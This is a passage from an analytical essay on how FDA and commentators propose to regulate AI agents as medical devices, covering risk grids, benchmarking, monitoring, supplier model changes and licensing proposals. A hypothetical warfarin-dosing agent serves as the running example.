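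If the manufacturer redesigned its agent to qualify for the US exclusion for decision support, the agent would fall outside device law. The same outdated interaction record could then lead to the same bleed, but neither the manufacturer nor the hospital would have to report it as a device injury. This gap in the law is documented, but there is no record of how many patients it affects. The MDR's reporting duties would still apply in Europe.

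### FDA's questions about monitoring

FDA (2024) raised the problem of outside services for a November 2024 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, asking how to monitor a device that "queries external consumer-grade AI services that are not themselves medical devices". It also asked how to keep a generative device consistent across many sites and how to compare it with the version the agency authorised.

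The question about outside services fits the warfarin agent's foundation model if the manufacturer rents a general commercial one, but it omits ordinary databases, where an outdated entry can be just as dangerous. A monitoring rule that covered only outside AI services would miss the antifungal case.

On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including generative ones. The topics included performance measures, data sources, monitoring tools, the interaction between people and AI, and triggers for reassessment (Malek, 2025, *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Comments were due by 1 December 2025. FDA said the request did not set new expectations for manufacturers.

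Malek suggests that the maker of an imaging product might describe how it combines automatic alerts about changed data with periodic reviews by radiologists. Under a similar arrangement for the warfarin agent, pharmacists would regularly review a sample of traces, including the database's replies. A pharmacist who knew about the March warning could spot the "minor" rating before any patient bled.

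Malek also points out that hospitals increasingly supply the data for such monitoring, which raises questions of patient consent, privacy law and licensing. An agent's traces contain patients' medicines and test results. If the agent runs inside the hospital, the manufacturer needs an agreement to receive the traces, preferably before any patient is injured.

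## Proposals for new oversight and the responses to them

Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* that existing rules are based on a static idea of a device, and that agents need adaptive oversight and more flexible routes to patients. This argument is stronger for an agent that manages a patient's whole hospital stay than for the warfarin agent, which has a single task that a reviewer can define.

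### Looser rules for agents

Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents* summarises two of Freyer and colleagues' proposed remedies, both of which would relax the law. Regulators could extend enforcement discretion, where they accept that a product is a device but temporarily don't enforce some of the requirements. Or they could classify some systems as non-devices even though they serve a medical purpose.

FDA already uses enforcement discretion for some software that recommends a single treatment. Under a wider policy, it could waive premarket review of the warfarin agent but still require incident reporting, whereas neither requirement would apply if the agent were not classed as a device. In Europe, creating a non-device class would probably require legislation, because the MDR defines a device by its medical purpose.

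Freyer and colleagues think regulatory sandboxes are useful for testing but require too much staff and money for widespread use. They also consider a more radical option, which is to regulate agents somewhat like clinicians, who gain independence as they show competence.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, makes a narrower argument in AEI's *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*. He argues that treating advanced analytical tools as devices could keep them out of electronic patient records, where they could combine many kinds of data. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support partly addresses this concern. But doctors will also find a recommendation harder to check when it draws on more entries in a record.

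### Licences for AI

Several proposals borrow from the way governments regulate doctors. In 2025, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked in *JAMA Internal Medicine* whether it was time to license AI as a medical practitioner. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, they would ideally have a new federal digital licensing board oversee licensing. The FDA could keep assessing products before sale, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 state authorities. Health systems with AI expertise would help deploy the products, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

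Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar case in *JAMA* in 2026, focusing on agents. In a passage that IOMC reproduces, they argue that the shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. They think existing rules poorly suit general-purpose systems that adapt, and prefer a licence based on continuing clinical evaluation.

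Patel and Blumenthal also want oversight that resembles the training and certification of clinicians, with supervised practice and regular assessments. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports their view that today's device frameworks "are ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI in clinical practice. Patel is a senior director at Google, which develops foundation models and has an interest in how regulators treat them.

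### What FDA published

In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, FDA cites all three proposals (Freyer's, Bergman's, and Patel and Blumenthal's) and adapts the clinician model to device law. FDA states that the paper, which contains 26 questions, is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority to do what it describes.

Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, because FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. The first draft may come sooner this time, since guidance on generative AI is on FDA's priority list for fiscal 2027.

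The FDA is considering a new approach because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual method of testing a representative sample. For the warfarin agent, this problem arises mainly with rare routes.

### The risk grid

FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and the other how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis, which for warfarin might look like this:

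| Position | What a warfarin product might do |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Show how the patient's INR has changed |
| Informational, action-directing | Propose a specific dose |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Enter a new prescription while a doctor supervises |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Change the prescription by itself |

Some of the FDA's examples show how the axes interact. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high, although the AI only provides information in both cases. An AI that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

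FDA would look at what an output does, whatever its wording. According to Hall Render, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. FDA would also consider whether a conversation that begins with general information might lead to instructions. Products for patients might rank higher than products for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

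Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risks that considers both the probability and the severity of harm. The grid uses independence in place of probability, since less oversight makes an error more likely to reach a patient.

The grid fits agents only roughly. A fixed dose calculator and the warfarin agent would occupy the same place on it, because each proposes a dose to a doctor and a wrong dose could be fatal, but only the agent needs repeated tests. The grid would be more useful for agents if FDA also considered how freely a product chooses its own steps.

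Covington also points out that FDA doesn't explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I, II and III.

### Ten things to benchmark

The evaluation before sale would have two stages. The first is benchmarking, which means testing the finished product on prepared cases outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which FDA would select those relevant to each product. The last column gives possible tests for the warfarin agent:

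| Element | What FDA would examine | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Whether the product recognises emergencies without false reassurance or needless alarm | The notes mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding |
| Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Whether it resists manipulation and keeps to its purpose, without refusing proper requests | A doctor asks about a different blood thinner |
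| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | Whether it shows false confidence about contested or outdated information | Two warfarin protocols disagree |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | The patient has just started an antibiotic |
| Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, and whether it settles on an answer too early | The latest INR is missing |
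| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Dose calculations, units and implausible values | The record gives an INR of 23 instead of 2.3 |
| Communication and comprehension | Clear language, empathy and the risk of excessive trust | The doctor must be able to see that no interaction check took place |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, the order of inputs and long conversations | The agent handles the same case 20 times |
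| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy | Testers compare dosing errors by age and ethnicity |
| Agentic competencies | Safe planning, recognising tool errors, and human checks before irreversible actions | The interaction database returns an empty reply |

The element on agentic competencies would catch many of the tool failures that Zhan and colleagues introduced into their clinical tests, but it does not specifically cover changes to the tool catalogue. An agent could respond well to an empty reply from the interaction database, yet consult the database less often after somebody rewrites the database's description. The manufacturer could test for this under the robustness element by running the same cases with several wordings of each tool's description and with the tools listed in different orders.

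The FDA wants manufacturers to fix the methods and pass marks in advance, and to use graders who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. A language model could be a grader if it met the same standard of independence. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients.

Independent organisations could maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They could keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. Scores would then be comparable, but only between products with similar tools. A test that supplies all the facts in one paragraph can't measure the abilities of an agent built to use a live patient record.

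Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more serious criticism is that FDA doesn't explain how manufacturers should set the design requirements that determine pass marks. The warfarin agent's score is meaningless until someone decides whether one skipped interaction check in 500 cases is acceptable.

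### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a hospital, so the second stage would test the product under more realistic conditions. FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In retrospective evaluation, the product works on data from real past patients, with synthetic cases added where data are scarce.
2. In shadow deployment, it handles live cases but has no effect on care. Fan and colleagues call this silent deployment.
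3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge its outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the outputs came from.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow patients whose care involves the product.

The FDA would not always require a prospective study. Shadow deployment seems the best first step for the warfarin agent. Testing it with actors would add little, since the agent gets its facts from records rather than conversation.

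When a case has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It also asks how many cases such comparisons need. Suppose the median doctor proposes a dangerous warfarin dose in 2% of cases, and the manufacturer wants to show that the agent is less than one percentage point worse. A test with a 5% risk of passing an agent that is a full point worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that equals the doctor, would need about 2,400 cases for the agent and another 2,400 for the doctors.

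Requiring an agent to match the median doctor protects patients less than it might seem to. Different doctors overlook different things, and a colleague or pharmacist may catch the mistake. If every hospital uses the same agent, they may all give the same wrong dose to patients on the same new antifungal. The manufacturer should compare the kinds of mistakes that the agent and doctors make, as well as the number.

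### Changes to other companies' models

Arnold & Porter report that FDA is considering how to handle changes to generative devices, including updates by a foundation model's supplier. The options they describe range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

After a change to the model, prompts, retrieval or safeguards, the manufacturer could rerun the original benchmarks and compare the new scores with the original ones. A predetermined change control plan could authorise some changes in advance, but the FDA acknowledges that changes to generative products may be hard to specify fully.

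This approach suits an agent because it tests the combined effect of a change. However, ordinary benchmark cases would rarely reveal a small rise in skipped interaction checks, so the baseline would need many extra cases in which a skipped check matters.

Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by a model's supplier. This would detect a change within about a day, but only if the change was large enough to affect the test results.

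### Master files for foundation models

A device maker that rents its model often can't tell FDA how the supplier trained it. FDA therefore suggests voluntary master files. The supplier would give the agency confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the supplier's permission. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a system for medicines, in which the maker of a gelatine capsule can tell FDA what the capsule is made of without telling the drug company that uses it.

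A file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its safeguards, and its results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients. It could also include a commitment to announce updates and say whether audit logs are available. FDA would not be approving the model, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

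The commitment to announce updates would be the most valuable part for the warfarin agent. The manufacturer might never see the rest of the file, so it would still have to judge each new version from its own tests. A capsule has a fixed recipe, but a supplier could replace its model without updating the file, so FDA would need each file to identify a particular version.

FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make voluntary files useful. Innolitics suggests a file could help a supplier attract medical customers. That may persuade health specialists, but medical devices are probably a small market for the largest suppliers. The proposal covers foundation models and the platforms that host them, so it would leave out the interaction database.

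### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA's most consequential question is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring, and recognises that somebody would have to evaluate them too.

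Innolitics, which asked FDA for this trade in 2024, thinks the arguments strongly favour it. A premarket study examines one version in one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to these companies, so it stands to gain from such a policy, but its point about changing products is sound.

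The number of patients put at risk depends on how quickly monitoring finds a fault. Suppose the warfarin agent skips 0.8% of necessary interaction checks, and FDA accepts a test of 300 relevant cases instead of 3,000. The agent would have a 9% chance of completing the shorter test without a failure, whereas the longer test would almost certainly expose the problem. If the agent then handled 274 such cases a day across a hospital network, it would skip about two checks a day. Pharmacists who reviewed 50 random traces a day would find their third skipped check after about a week. By then, about 16 patients would have received unchecked doses.

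That may be acceptable if it makes a useful product available sooner, especially as most of those patients would not be taking a dangerous combination. But this reasoning holds only because reviewers can see a skipped check in the trace. They could easily miss an outdated interaction record when reviewing traces, and incident reports would be a weak safeguard.

The trade also makes more sense for prospective clinical studies than for benchmark tests. A clinical study is slow and expensive, and FDA could reasonably accept a smaller one if the manufacturer monitored patients well. Benchmark cases are cheap to run once written, so shortening that test would save the manufacturer little and expose patients to faults that the full test could have found.

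Lenz doubts that FDA will follow through. The agency's existing guidance on benefits and risks already allows data collected after a product goes on sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience FDA has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority. Without a way to enforce them, FDA would have given up its strongest power, keeping a product off the market until the evidence is good enough.

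Commentators also disagree about who would benefit. Innolitics expects the trade to save manufacturers money. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a market study by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that oversight throughout a product's life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market. Both effects are possible, because a small company might find it easier to launch an agent but harder to pay for years of pharmacists' reviews.

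### What the responses asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the advice varied widely. The disagreements are mainly about who should be responsible, how to measure risk and whether existing rules are enough.

Groups representing healthcare providers want developers, not doctors, to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. The argument is convincing for the warfarin agent's model and tools, which a doctor can't inspect, but less so for changes a hospital makes itself, such as adding a protocol to the index.

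In an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technology to manage complex AI, according to 24x7. Their patients could get the least protection if the FDA relied on hospitals to monitor agents.

In a press release, the American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. A resolution from its June 2026 meeting, quoted in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), goes further on autonomous systems. It asks for transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy, and commits the AMA to study the licensing of AI that performs clinical functions. One delegate, Avani Patel, insisted that medicine must remain under physicians' oversight. Auditable data would be a good basis for overseeing agents if the data included the agents'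 traces.

Business groups are more worried about how the rules are written. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that a small difference in how FDA describes a product could lead to much heavier requirements, and that companies would then design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. A manufacturer might, for example, have the warfarin agent list three doses instead of one, without making it any less likely to skip an interaction check.

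The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering patient information, recognising when to escalate and responding to new facts. Such tests would suit agents if the tasks included choosing tools and noticing when one has failed. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and foundation model suppliers, so it naturally prefers limited rules, but the clear criteria it demands would help reviewers too.

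Device makers had mixed reactions before the deadline. Sharif Vakili, head of UpDoc, praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors. Elad Walach, head of the imaging company Aidoc, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

Some trade groups had already argued that new rules might be unnecessary. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device lobby AdvaMed thought FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The Consumer Technology Association asked FDA to try existing frameworks first and welcomed its use of predetermined change control plans. Relying on these plans is reasonable for changes that a manufacturer controls, but not for a supplier's unannounced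 update.

Luis Gil Abinader of the patient advocacy group Generation Patient, which focuses on young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when companies don't market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. She says vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

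These positions leave the hardest questions about agents largely unanswered. FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation when they take several steps autonomously, use outside tools and give people fewer opportunities to review their work. Making developers accountable would give them a reason to test a new tool description, but would not settle whether they need FDA's permission to use it.

### How far an agent resembles a clinician

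The best reason to compare agents with clinicians is that a doctor's licence covers many cases on which the doctor was never tested. The licence is based on an examination that samples knowledge and judgement, and on supervised practice. Doctors also choose their own reference books and calculators without asking a regulator. If the comparison held, a licensed agent could choose its tools in much the same way, and choosing them at run time would cause no special legal difficulty.

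An exam predicts a doctor's later work because human abilities tend to correlate. A doctor who can explain why one antibiotic strengthens warfarin will probably think to check other antibiotics too. Models are less predictable. *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026) quotes an expert named McCoy on models' "fragile frontier": a model can do exceedingly well on one test and fail abysmally on another. Faghih and colleagues also found that one boastful sentence could redirect most of a model's tool calls. Advertising influences doctors too, but a doctor who noticed that a database had no entry for a common drug would probably stop trusting it.

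Licensing also depends on the person who passed the exam being the person who treats the patients. Doctors change slowly, through experience, illness or age, but a supplier could replace the warfarin agent's foundation model overnight without changing its name or licence. If the licensing board examined the agent once a year and the supplier changed the model at a random time, the new version would treat patients for six months on average before its next exam. A careless doctor also harms only their own patients, while every hospital's copy of the agent could go wrong on the same day.

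Doctors have professional duties and can lose their income and reputation, which gives them a personal reason to admit doubt, ask a colleague or stay late to check a result. Suspending an agent's licence would stop it from treating patients, but only the company behind it would have anything to lose. In an editorial in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the licensing proposal "a clever thought experiment". The summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's page of the same name lists two obstacles: defining who is responsible and ensuring that regulators have enough expertise.

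Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* explains that Bressman and colleagues, who support licensing, would make liability depend on the AI's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when AI performs restricted or high-risk functions. The developer would be responsible, even for malpractice, when a model has some autonomy in lower-risk functions. Companies could then buy insurance, and insurers would have a reason to demand good evidence.

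This rule settles who pays in many cases, but it could do so unfairly. Warfarin dosing is a high-risk function, so the doctor and hospital would be liable for a bleed even if the manufacturer had let the supplier change the model without notice. The healthcare groups oppose this outcome. A fairer rule would also consider who controlled the part that failed.

Supporters of licensing respond to the problem of change by saying that a licence would depend on continuing evaluation, not on one exam. Bressman and colleagues compare worries about drifting AI to nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors, which licensing helped to address. Continuing evaluation could work for gradual drift, but to cope with an overnight update, the licence would have to apply to one configuration and lapse when that configuration changed, until the new one passed its tests. The licensing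 board would then do much the same work as a device regulator that controls changes.

The FDA's version avoids part of this problem because it would evaluate the finished product as configured rather than the model's general ability. It borrows exams and supervised practice from medicine but leaves the legal duties with the manufacturer. This seems more workable than a separate licence when the agent has a closed tool catalogue. But neither approach yet specifies who would check a tool that an agent finds by itself before a patient's treatment depends on it.
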